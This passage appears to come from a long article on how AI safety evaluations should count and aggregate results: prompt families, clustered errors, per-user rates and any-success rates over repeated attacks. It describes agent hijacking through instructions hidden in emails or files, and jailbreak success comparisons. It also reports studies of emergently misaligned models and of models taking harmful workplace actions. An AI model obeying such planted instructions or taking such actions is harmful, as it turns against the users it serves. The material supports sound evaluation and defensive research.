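*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework and software for fitting such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The framework can simultaneously represent responses within prompts, prompts within subdomains and subdomains within domains. It is Bayesian, so the analyst also states in advance which values of the unknown quantities are plausible, using prior distributions. The team designed it partly for agents, whose tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each to run, and argues that it gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

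Luettgau and colleagues criticize Miller's methods for relying on approximations that require about 20 to 30 data points per group. They have a good point about small samples. Their objection that the methods assume normally distributed data is less convincing. Miller's intervals require the average over many families to be roughly normal, and it can be even when every score is 0 or 1.

One of their examples shows why repeated attempts need their own statistical model. They ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern poorly because it places most success rates near a common middle value. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, had better estimated accuracy on new data.

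A multilevel model can also change what the overall figure means. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, while the multilevel estimate is about 65%, midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues describe the higher figure as an overestimate caused by the larger number of reasoning questions. But neither figure is an error in itself, since the average weights every question equally and the multilevel estimate weights every domain equally.

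The priors deserve the same attention. In that example, the prior for the spread between domains put 95% of its weight on values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains turned out to be about 1.8 apart. With thousands of answers, the data outweighed the prior. With 20 answers per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together, and a reader might have concluded that the model was about equally good at both. So when data are scarce, partial pooling steadies estimates partly by relying on an assumption that the data can't adequately check. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the assumption is at least explicit, so others can criticize it. They also recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting the model.

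The mixed models that NIST proposes have the same basic structure, with a random effect for the difficulty of each question. The agency tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages. Their narrower intervals depend on assumptions, which the fitted models offer some ways to test.

Mixed models also separate the variation in scores between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at each question, but differed more between questions. On judging whether arguments are valid, they were less consistent on each question and differed less between questions. Because of this difference, which the average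 of 83% doesn't show, an evaluator with money for more runs should write new questions about tables but repeat the existing ones about arguments.

### Safety studies that count families

Safety researchers have begun to treat the prompt family as the unit, and how much this affects their results depends on the conclusion being tested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one unit. It reports that a model trained on narrowly bad examples gave broadly misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 judged responses, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. That interval is about three and a half times as wide as it would be if the responses were independent, when it would run from about 25.8% to 29.6%.

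The paper uses more than one unit of analysis. It states that rates from its different experiments rest on different sets of questions, judge runs and units of aggregation, so it compares each result only with its own control. This is a reasonable way to handle mixed units, provided that readers do not compare the percentages across experiments themselves.

The headline result of a much larger study stayed almost the same after regrouping. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges notice when a prompt for an image generator looks harmless but carries a hateful or otherwise harmful meaning in a particular culture. It used 10,709 prompts, written from 1,452 "harm vectors", each a documented symbol, gesture or practice with such a meaning. That is about seven prompts per vector. On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge given background knowledge about the relevant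 region rated the prompts 0.82 points more harmful on average than a judge without it.

For their main statistical tests, Jang and colleagues averaged the prompts within 1,410 clusters that shared a documented rationale. The gap became 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.86. Clusters of similar size carry similar weight under both methods, so averaging was unlikely to change the estimate much. The gap was also so large relative to its uncertainty that it would have been distinguishable from zero even with a much larger standard error.

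The finer conclusions depended more on the unit. The team also tested the gap separately for each combination of six regions and ten types of harm, with a correction for making 60 tests at once. Of the 60 gaps, 42 were positive and significant by prompt, but only 23 were by cluster. The gaps that lost significance came from small groups, and none changed sign. Hateful content in East Asia, for example, has 251 prompts but only 34 clusters, and its gap of 0.50 is not significant by cluster after the correction. The choice of unit therefore does not affect the conclusion about whether such a blind spot exists, but it does affect decisions about which regions and harms to work on first.

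Even the clustered interval covers only one source of uncertainty. A single language model served as both judges in the main experiment. When Jang and colleagues tried eight other models on the East Asian prompts, with a simpler version of the regional background, the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.82. These gaps are not directly comparable with the main result, but a claim about automated judges in general needs results from more than one model, however many prompts each model rates.

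### When the model is the cluster

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) made such a general claim in *Lumen-bench* and chose their unit to match. They gave 30 models access to workplace tools, such as functions for filtering job applicants or deleting files, and asked them to do plainly unethical things. Each of 108 scenarios appeared in five languages, in six versions (one without social pressure and five with different kinds of it) and under two system prompts (standing instructions to the model), only one of which told the model to refuse unethical requests. This made 6,480 trials per model and 194,400 in all.

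Bonás and colleagues wanted to know whether models in general behave worse in other languages than in English. The number of trials, 194,400, is the wrong sample size for that question because a single bad model contributes thousands of them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, when instructed to refuse, took the harmful action in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones. The researchers therefore calculated one difference between languages for each model and tested the 30 differences.

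In their Mandarin results, the choice of unit changes the conclusion. With the instruction to refuse, the published rates imply that about 3.0% of Mandarin trials across all models ended in a harmful action, against about 1.4% of English ones. Yet only seven models did worse in Mandarin, while nine did better and 14 tied. The rate did roughly double across these trials, but that does not support the claim that a typical model is less safe in Mandarin. For Hindi, both units show worse results than for English. The rate across all trials was about 5.4%, and 14 models did worse than in English while four did better, a difference that remained significant after correction for testing four languages.

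Using the model as the unit leaves open how far the result extends to other requests, because all 30 differences come from the same 108 scenarios, which the test treats as fixed. Without the instruction to refuse, Hindi was also significantly worse than English (adjusted p = 0.035), but the p-value rose to 0.081 on a subset of 102 scenarios. A claim about new models and new scenarios would need to account for grouping by model and by scenario at the same time, because every model was tested on every scenario.

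### Too few families

Clustered methods replace a large number of prompts with a small number of families, but the mathematics behind them works best when there are many families. With 20 families, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is slightly too small. A common correction uses 2.09, which widens the interval in the worked example from 5.2–14.8% to about 4.8–15.2%. A harder problem is that 20 families give a poor estimate of how much families differ. If two of them account for most failures, another set of 20 might easily have contained no such families, or four, and the standard error calculated from the first set would not reflect that possibility.

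The problem also appears in careful work. Bonás and colleagues estimated that removing the instruction to refuse multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5, with an interval from 6.5 to 20.1. They clustered the data by model but had to exclude three models that never took a harmful action. The interval is therefore based on 27 clusters, and they call it approximate. *BioDisclose*, with 24 scenarios, has a similar problem.

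Going back to counting prompts when there are few families, as critics sometimes recommend, would replace a rough interval with one that is precisely calculated but far too narrow. A prior can help if the analyst knows how much families usually differ, perhaps from earlier benchmarks. Otherwise, evaluators need to write more families.

### Where one family ends

Evaluators also have to decide which prompts belong together, and they can reasonably disagree. Jang and colleagues could have used the 1,452 vectors or the 1,410 shared rationales, which happen to be nearly the same. The choice matters more in a jailbreak benchmark, where two prompts may share only a seed or only an attack, and either could make their results similar.

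Models also come in families. Eight of the 30 models in *Lumen-bench* belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, including the three with the highest rates of harmful actions. If models from one developer share training data and methods, 30 overstates the number of independent models, just as 500 overstated the number of independent prompts.

If the families are too narrow, related prompts end up in different families and the standard error is usually too small. If they are too broad, the standard error is calculated from few clusters and becomes unreliable. An evaluator can compute the result under each plausible grouping and report whether the conclusion changes, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does for some of its measurements. This takes little work once the labels exist, and it prevents an evaluator from reporting only the grouping that gives the narrowest interval.

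Grouping prompts into families can affect the average as well as its margin of error. Miller's formula weights every prompt equally. Averaging the family rates instead weights every family equally, so a family of one counts as much as a family of 25. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the nonprofit METR chose a compromise. It weighted each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, which gives a family of 25 five times the total weight of a family of one. To calculate its intervals, METR repeatedly redrew the families at random, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and measured how much the result varied.

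### Whether to cluster at all

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022), which Miller cites for the technique, the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues reject the common rule that correlated data always need clustered standard errors. They argue that for a simple average, the decision depends on how the researcher drew the sample. If the researcher first drew some clusters from a larger population of clusters and then drew observations within them, the standard error has to account for the clusters that were left out. If the researcher drew individual observations at random from the whole population, the standard error doesn't need to be clustered, even when some observations resemble each other.

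In a safety test, whether to cluster standard errors by topic depends on how the developer chose the conversations and which topics it wants to draw conclusions about, even when the data look the same. Suppose a developer draws 500 conversations at random from millions of real ones, and 25 of them concern tax fraud. Those 25 may well have similar results, but the ordinary standard error is still correct for the failure rate in that traffic, because each conversation was drawn independently. If the developer instead picks 20 topics and collects 25 conversations on each, it has to cluster by topic to generalize to topics it didn't pick. If it only wants to draw conclusions about those 20, clustering would make the interval too wide.

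Most safety benchmarks fit none of these descriptions neatly, because their authors wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them. A clustered standard error then has to be read as an estimate of how much the result would change if the same people wrote another set of scenarios in the same way. This is usually a better guide than the ordinary standard error, but it doesn't account for kinds of request they would never have thought of.

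## The view that the single interaction is what matters

Any way of grouping prompts produces a rate for the group, but a user sends one request and gets one response. If that response does harm, it doesn't help the user that 495 of the 500 responses in a test were fine. People who hold this view conclude that a safety claim is about what happens to one user in one exchange, so evaluators should record and publish the result of every exchange. Readers can then compute averages from the individual results, which they couldn't recover if only an average were published.

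Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made an early case for this view, covering AI systems in general, in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023). They argued that an overall score makes it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the individual results that would help. They cited a 2018 analysis that found full results in only 4% of papers from top AI venues.

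One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. A woman with darker skin who relied on the 90% figure would expect a one-in-ten chance of error, when the rate for her group was about one in three. In another example, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital might still reasonably choose the system, but a patient with one of those cancers would have been better off with any of the radiologists.

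Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or only on the proportion of results that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a proportion an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers may apply a probability to cases that the test never covered. They also calculate that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk after accounting for how often real users make the tested requests.

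### Two models that fail 1% of the time

Suppose that models A and B each fail on 1% of responses. With model A, every prompt has a 1% chance of failing each time someone sends it. With model B, 1% of prompts always fail and the other 99% never do. The chance that a user meets at least one failure depends on what the user does:

| What the user does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one prompt, drawn at random | 1% | 1% |
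| Sends it again after a failure | 1% | 100% |
| Sends it again after an acceptable response | 1% | 0% |
| Sends the same random prompt 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Sends 100 different random prompts | 63% | 63% |

With model A, all users face the same small risk on every message, whatever the topic. With model B, most requests carry no risk, but someone who asks about one of the bad topics gets a harmful response every time, even after regenerating it. If people tend to return to the same topics, B's failures will also fall on the same people repeatedly. Model B is 99% safe on average, but that figure doesn't reflect the risk these people face.

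The developer has to respond differently too. B's developer can find the bad prompts and train the model on them. A's developer has no such list, and would do better with a second check on every response. (An attacker who keeps resending one prompt gets much further with A.)

If an evaluator samples one response to each of 10,000 random prompts, both models will produce about 100 failures, and no analysis of those results can distinguish the models. Sampling a second response to each prompt is enough to distinguish them. Model C is a less extreme case, in which 2% of prompts produce failures half the time and the rest never do.

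| Expected result for 10,000 prompts, two responses each | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that fail twice | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Prompts that fail once | 198 | 0 | 100 |
| Share of all responses that fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The evaluator has to use the same sampling settings that users get. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it will give nearly the same response to a prompt every time, so any model will look like B.

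### Splitting the variance

The same contrast has a compact mathematical form. As before, $p_i$ is the chance that a response to prompt $i$ fails, $v$ measures how inconsistent the responses to a single prompt are, and $s^2$ measures how much prompts differ. If the overall failure rate is $\mu$, a single pass-or-fail score on a random prompt has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the law of total variance divides it into two parts:

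$$\mu(1-\mu) = v + s^2$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part prediction noise and the second data noise. The total is 0.0099 for all three models. It is all prediction noise for A and all data noise for B. For C, the two parts are almost equal, at 0.0050 and 0.0049.

The split also gives the chance that a retry fails after a first failure. Two responses to a random prompt both fail with probability $\mu^2 + s^2$, the average of $p_i^2$. Dividing by the chance that the first one fails gives

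$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = \mu + \frac{s^2}{\mu}$$

This is 1% for A, 100% for B and 50% for C. A user can therefore judge from the variance components whether it is worth asking again.

The two reasoning tasks on which NIST found average scores of about 83% differ in this way, though much less sharply. After a wrong answer, a second try at the same question is more likely to be wrong again for the word problems about tables than for the questions about whether an argument is valid. It can also be hard to guess which questions are difficult. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Keller and colleagues found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. If the same is true of harmful requests, an evaluator who picks out risky prompts by judgement will miss some, and has to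 measure which prompts are risky.

A sceptic could object that a single interaction has no failure rate, because it either fails or it doesn't, and any "chance" of failure belongs to a group of similar cases. This is correct, and it is a serious obstacle in medicine, where a doctor cannot treat the same patient 300 times from the same starting point. An evaluator can do almost exactly that with a language model, by sending the same prompt under the same settings 300 times. The resulting rate is still an average over a group, but the group is so narrow that the rate describes the user's situation about as closely as any number could, at least for the first message of a conversation.

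### Tying claims to the level of the evidence

In real products, the prompt and the model do not settle the response between them. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argued that every claim about alignment (roughly, whether a system does what people want from it) should state the level at which the evaluators collected their evidence. They distinguish four levels:

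- **Model:** properties that come from training.
- **Response:** the quality of outputs to fixed inputs, which most benchmarks measure.
- **Interaction:** how the model behaves over several turns, for example whether it asks about an unclear request or remembers what the user said.
- **Deployment:** the behaviour of a whole system in a workplace or product, with its policies and human oversight.

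They argue that behaviour $B$ depends on the model $M$, the scaffolding $S$ around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface) and the context $C$, so that $B = f(M, S, C)$. They imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. An evaluator could not tell which service is safer by testing the model alone.

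Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders rate eleven benchmarks, and later five more, on eight properties of interaction. None of the 16 scored whether a response helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench, a test of tool-using agents, got even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. Even WildBench, whose tasks were selected from over a million logs of real chats, scores a single response to each task.

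The coders agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87). The rubric is more open to dispute, since it comes from research on human-computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another tradition would have produced a different audit. They also resolved borderline cases towards the lower score. For example, one coder gave HELM, a broad Stanford benchmark, partial credit for helping users to verify answers, but the final score was zero. Few of the 16 benchmarks test for harmful output, so the audit is better evidence about alignment benchmarks in general than about the safety tests discussed here.

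Their second study tested whether the missing measurements matter. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under each of four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user verify the answer. The averages below cover the 12 prompts that left out something the model needed to know.

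| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Agree a plan first | Support verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

As a plain chatbot, Llama is the best of the three models at helping users check its answers. When the models are instructed to help users do this, Claude is far ahead, and Llama does worse than it did without the instructions. A company that used the first column to choose a model and then added the instructions would have picked Llama, even though Claude performs much better with them.

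Each average is based on only 12 transcripts, and the same 12 prompts recur in every column, although the paper's significance test treats all 48 scores for a model as independent. This problem does not affect the result for Claude, because all 12 transcripts reached the maximum score. The result for GPT-4o is weaker because 12 prompts cannot rule out a modest effect, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the model in places as "categorically unchanged". The differences for Llama were not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

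They also propose that evidence at one level is enough for a claim at that level but gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. If this means that a deployed system can be no better than the model inside it, their own experiment contradicts it, because Claude's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the instructions changed. It would be more accurate to say that higher levels can be either safer or less safe than a result at one level suggests, since a filter can make a product safer than its model and a badly designed memory feature can make it less safe.

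Defenders of standard benchmarks reply that nobody can compare models if every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model in each of a few standard scaffolds, which would keep models comparable and show how much the comparison depends on the setting. They also offer a six-row reporting form that allows "not measured" as an entry. The last row lists the combinations of model, scaffold and context that the evidence supports, so readers can check whether theirs is included.

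### Messages, conversations and users

Developers have the records of real use, and they publish figures in several units. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These are the best pair of figures in the announcement to compare because, unlike the two suicide figures, they share one definition. The fivefold gap between them therefore comes from counting users rather than messages.

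If $n$ is the average number of messages per user in the week, and $f$ is the average number of flagged messages among users who have at least one, then

$$\text{message rate} = \text{user rate} \times \frac{f}{n}$$

For emotional attachment, $f/n$ is 0.03/0.15, or one fifth. If the average user sent 30 messages that week, the users with signs of attachment sent an average of six flagged messages each. They may each have sent about six, or most may have sent one and a few may have sent hundreds. These two cases would call for quite different help. For possible psychosis or mania, the ratio is about one seventh, but OpenAI rounds the message rate to 0.01%, so the true ratio could be from about 1/15 to 1/4.

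Converting one rate into the other requires $f$ and $n$. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations of ten messages, and a classifier flags 100 of the 100,000 messages.

| Where the 100 flagged messages are | Messages | Conversations | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of 100 users | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| One in every conversation of 10 users | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten in a single conversation of each of 10 users | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
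| Every message of one user | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The message rate is the same in every row, but the user rate varies by a factor of 100. The second and third rows have the same user rate but differ tenfold in conversations.

A user rate also depends on the length of the period measured, and OpenAI's figures cover a week. Over a year, the share of users showing signs of attachment would still be about 0.15% if they were the same people every week, but close to 8% if they were different people each week. The message rate would be 0.03% in both cases.

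Classification errors also affect message rates and user rates differently. OpenAI warns that its detection has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. The message rate would double, to 0.02%. The user rate would rise about fivefold if users send 30 messages a week, because each message is another chance for an error and about 0.3% of users would be wrongly flagged at least once.

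Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied OpenAI's percentages by 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each for suicidal intent and emotional attachment. The percentages are shares of users, so the results count people. The three numbers can't be added up because some users show more than one kind of risk, as OpenAI notes. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

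OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. We can't tell from this figure alone how often the model responded badly before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%, and those are very different risks for a person in distress.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, uses the conversation as its unit of analysis. Language models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when the model confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

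Sharma and colleagues also found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore weighted heavily towards programmers and is a poor guide for someone who wants advice about a marriage.

To protect privacy, the team analyzed each conversation separately, so the study cannot show how many people were involved. The roughly 1,100 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs could have come from 1,100 users or from a much smaller group who returned every day. The similarity between the study's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania also doesn't show that the two products are alike, because the first figure is a share of conversations and largely concerns what the model did,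 while the second is a share of users and concerns what they wrote.

In October 2026, OpenAI published figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and less than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. A single session of that length equals at least twelve days of average use. Anyone worried about long sessions needs the second figure and needs to know whether the same teenagers have these sessions every week.

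### Harm that builds up over many replies

A good average can conceal bad interactions, but it is also a mistake to conclude from a series of acceptable replies that the whole relationship is safe. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but together they gradually shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence. A bias too slight to matter much in one hiring decision may matter a good deal over a hundred. Warmth that is harmless in one reply may lead to an unhealthy attachment over months.

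Some problems in long conversations are single bad replies that come late. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but respond worse after many more messages. Evaluators can still catch this by scoring one reply at a time if they start from a long conversation instead of an empty one.

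Other harms do not appear in any single reply. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges in which users had Claude write their romantic messages, with exact wording, emojis and advice on when to send them. Drafting one such message is ordinary help, but over many messages the user may stop deciding what to say, and a judge who sees only one draft cannot notice this. In most of the groups of conversations that showed potential to distort beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on, often because the user kept building on the model's last confirmation.

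Asking users to rate each reply would not fix this. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. People may like a reply that confirms their suspicions and regret acting on it only later, if at all.

Risk can even be spread over several conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI explains that a request may look harmless unless the model knows what the same person said earlier. In rare high-risk cases, a model now writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. In tests that spread the warning signs over multiple conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe responses 39% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% more often in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were within one long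 conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%. Like the 65% reduction, these are relative changes reported without a starting point, so a 50% improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

A safeguard that works over time must also be tested using the right unit. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. The institute also tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents to dangerous conversations. The sample for that test should be counted in accounts linked to a parent rather than prompts, and the institute created somewhat more than a dozen such accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on these new accounts.

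OpenAI disputed the result. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company said that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced a notification. Settling this would require following more accounts for longer, rather than sending another 4,000 prompts on the first day.

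Harms of this kind challenge the view on its own terms. If what matters is what happens to a person, one response is sometimes too small a unit, and the evaluator has to count conversations, or people over several months. Evidence about these harms is also the hardest to get, because a developer would have to link everything a person has written and study it as a whole.

### Cost, noise and contamination

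Critics of individual results have a strong statistical objection. If a prompt produces no failures in five samples, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at a 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 responses without a failure. For a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, that means generating and judging 299,000 responses, and they would provide no information about prompts outside the benchmark.

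Small samples also produce false alarms. Suppose a model resembles A, with a failure rate of exactly 1% on each of 1,000 prompts. With five samples each, about 49 prompts will fail at least once. A reader of the published results might take these for the model's weak spots, although they are no worse than the rest. Testing the 49 again on fresh samples would expose the mistake, since only two or three would fail a second time, whereas with model B every prompt that failed would fail again.

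Burnell and colleagues anticipated this problem and advise researchers to choose in advance, where possible, which features to examine, to correct for multiple comparisons, and to use large and varied test sets. They also admit that labelling every item takes a lot of work. These precautions help with groups of items, but results for a single item with five responses remain noisy whatever the researcher does. There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping individual results than for drawing a conclusion from each one.

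In real use, part of the burden of reviewing single interactions falls on people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Automated classification scales better but makes errors, and privacy limits what anyone can publish. Sharma and colleagues released summaries of groups of similar conversations, with illustrative phrases instead of long quotations. Outsiders can use these summaries to learn what kinds of things go wrong, but they cannot count the cases themselves.

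Publishing test items is also a problem because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores will then overstate how safe the model is on new requests. If the items are harmful requests, publishing them also risks giving attackers a list of prompts that work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new program, announced in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden from model developers.

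But evaluators can publish the results without the prompts. A file could list each prompt's number, category and family label, along with the outcome of every sampled response. Readers could then tell model A from model B, compute clustered standard errors and weight the categories differently, and developers would have nothing to train on. Outsiders still couldn't check whether the judge had marked a response correctly, or look for a pattern that the labels miss. Someone independent would have to read the prompts and responses to do that, under an agreement to keep them private.

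## The view that one success in many attempts counts as failure

An attacker who gets a refusal can send the request again, reword it or start a new conversation. If the goal is to obtain dangerous instructions or to make an AI system leak a company's files, one success does the damage, however many refusals came before it. People who work on security therefore often treat all the attempts at one goal as a single unit, and count the model as having failed if any attempt succeeds.

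A low failure rate per response is much less reassuring on this view. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

### From one attempt to many

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent and $p$ stays the same.

1. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$.
2. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$.
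3. At least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$.

Averaging this last quantity over the prompts in a test gives the expected any-success rate, which can differ greatly between models with the same one-attempt rate. The table again uses model A, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, model B, which always fails on 1% of prompts, and model C, which fails half the time on 2% of prompts.

| Attempts at each prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
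|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 25 | 22% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% | 2.0% |

If an evaluator knows only the 1% average and puts it into the formula, the answer for 25 attempts is 22%. That is right for A and far too high for B and C. The error always runs in this direction, because $1-(1-p)^K$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. With 25 attempts, raising $p$ from 0 to 10% lifts the chance of at least one success from 0 to 93%, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds almost nothing. Mathematicians call such a function concave, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is never greater than the function of the average. Extra attempts also can't reduce the chance of success, so if $\mu$ is the one-attempt rate,

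$$\mu \;\le\; \text{any-success rate} \;\le\; 1-(1-\mu)^K$$

Model A is at the upper limit and model B is at the lower one. Extra attempts gain an attacker nothing against B, because the first attempt succeeds on its bad prompts and all 25 fail on its good ones.

B's advantage disappears when the attacker sends different prompts instead of repeating one. If a refused request has many rewordings and 1% of them work, B is no safer than A for that goal. This is a good reason to count goals instead of prompts when the attacker can rephrase.

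### Repeated attempts to hijack an agent

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, can be hijacked. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website, and the agent may follow them when it reads that material for its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports how often this worked in tests. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, so the numbers are now of historical interest.

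Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80%.

That rise is much smaller than it would have been if every attack had the same chance of working. With a 57% chance on each try, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the rate would have reached practically 100%. The attacks must therefore have differed greatly in how likely they were to work. Both figures would fit, for example, if a fifth of the attacks never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time. Success rates may have varied within each malicious task as well as between tasks, since CAISI's unit is a scenario that pairs a malicious task with the legitimate one the user asked for.

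CAISI also argues that the tasks differ too much in harm for one average to describe the risk. They ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown recipient to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The file theft rarely worked but would be serious if it did. Running a malicious program often worked and could enable many other attacks. An any-success rate has the same weakness as an average, because it counts a harmless email and a ransom demand equally.

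Tailoring attacks to the model helped the attackers more than repetition did. The new attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed specifically for this model had an 81% success rate on user tasks held back for testing, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The formula assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but a capable attacker raises it by learning from each refusal.

### Comparing unequal numbers of attempts

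Extra attempts raise the any-success rate of almost any attack, so a researcher can make a method look better by giving it more of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023. The new method had an attack success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31. For the new method, the researchers had sampled 392 responses to each prompt (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the established method, they had sampled a single response from the final version of each attack. An attack that succeeds on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The two figures estimate different things, so the gap doesn't show which method is more effective.

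Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on the smaller 7B and 13B versions of the model, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the any-success rate climbed as the settings became more random. Many prompts became less likely to produce a failure, but others went from almost never producing one to doing so slightly more often, which makes a large difference over 49 attempts.

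The any-success rate can rise while the one-attempt rate stays the same. In an invented example, a model always fails on 20% of prompts and never fails on the rest, so both rates are 20%. If the model instead fails 96% of the time on the first group and 2% of the time on half of the remaining prompts, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the any-success rate over 49 attempts is 45%.

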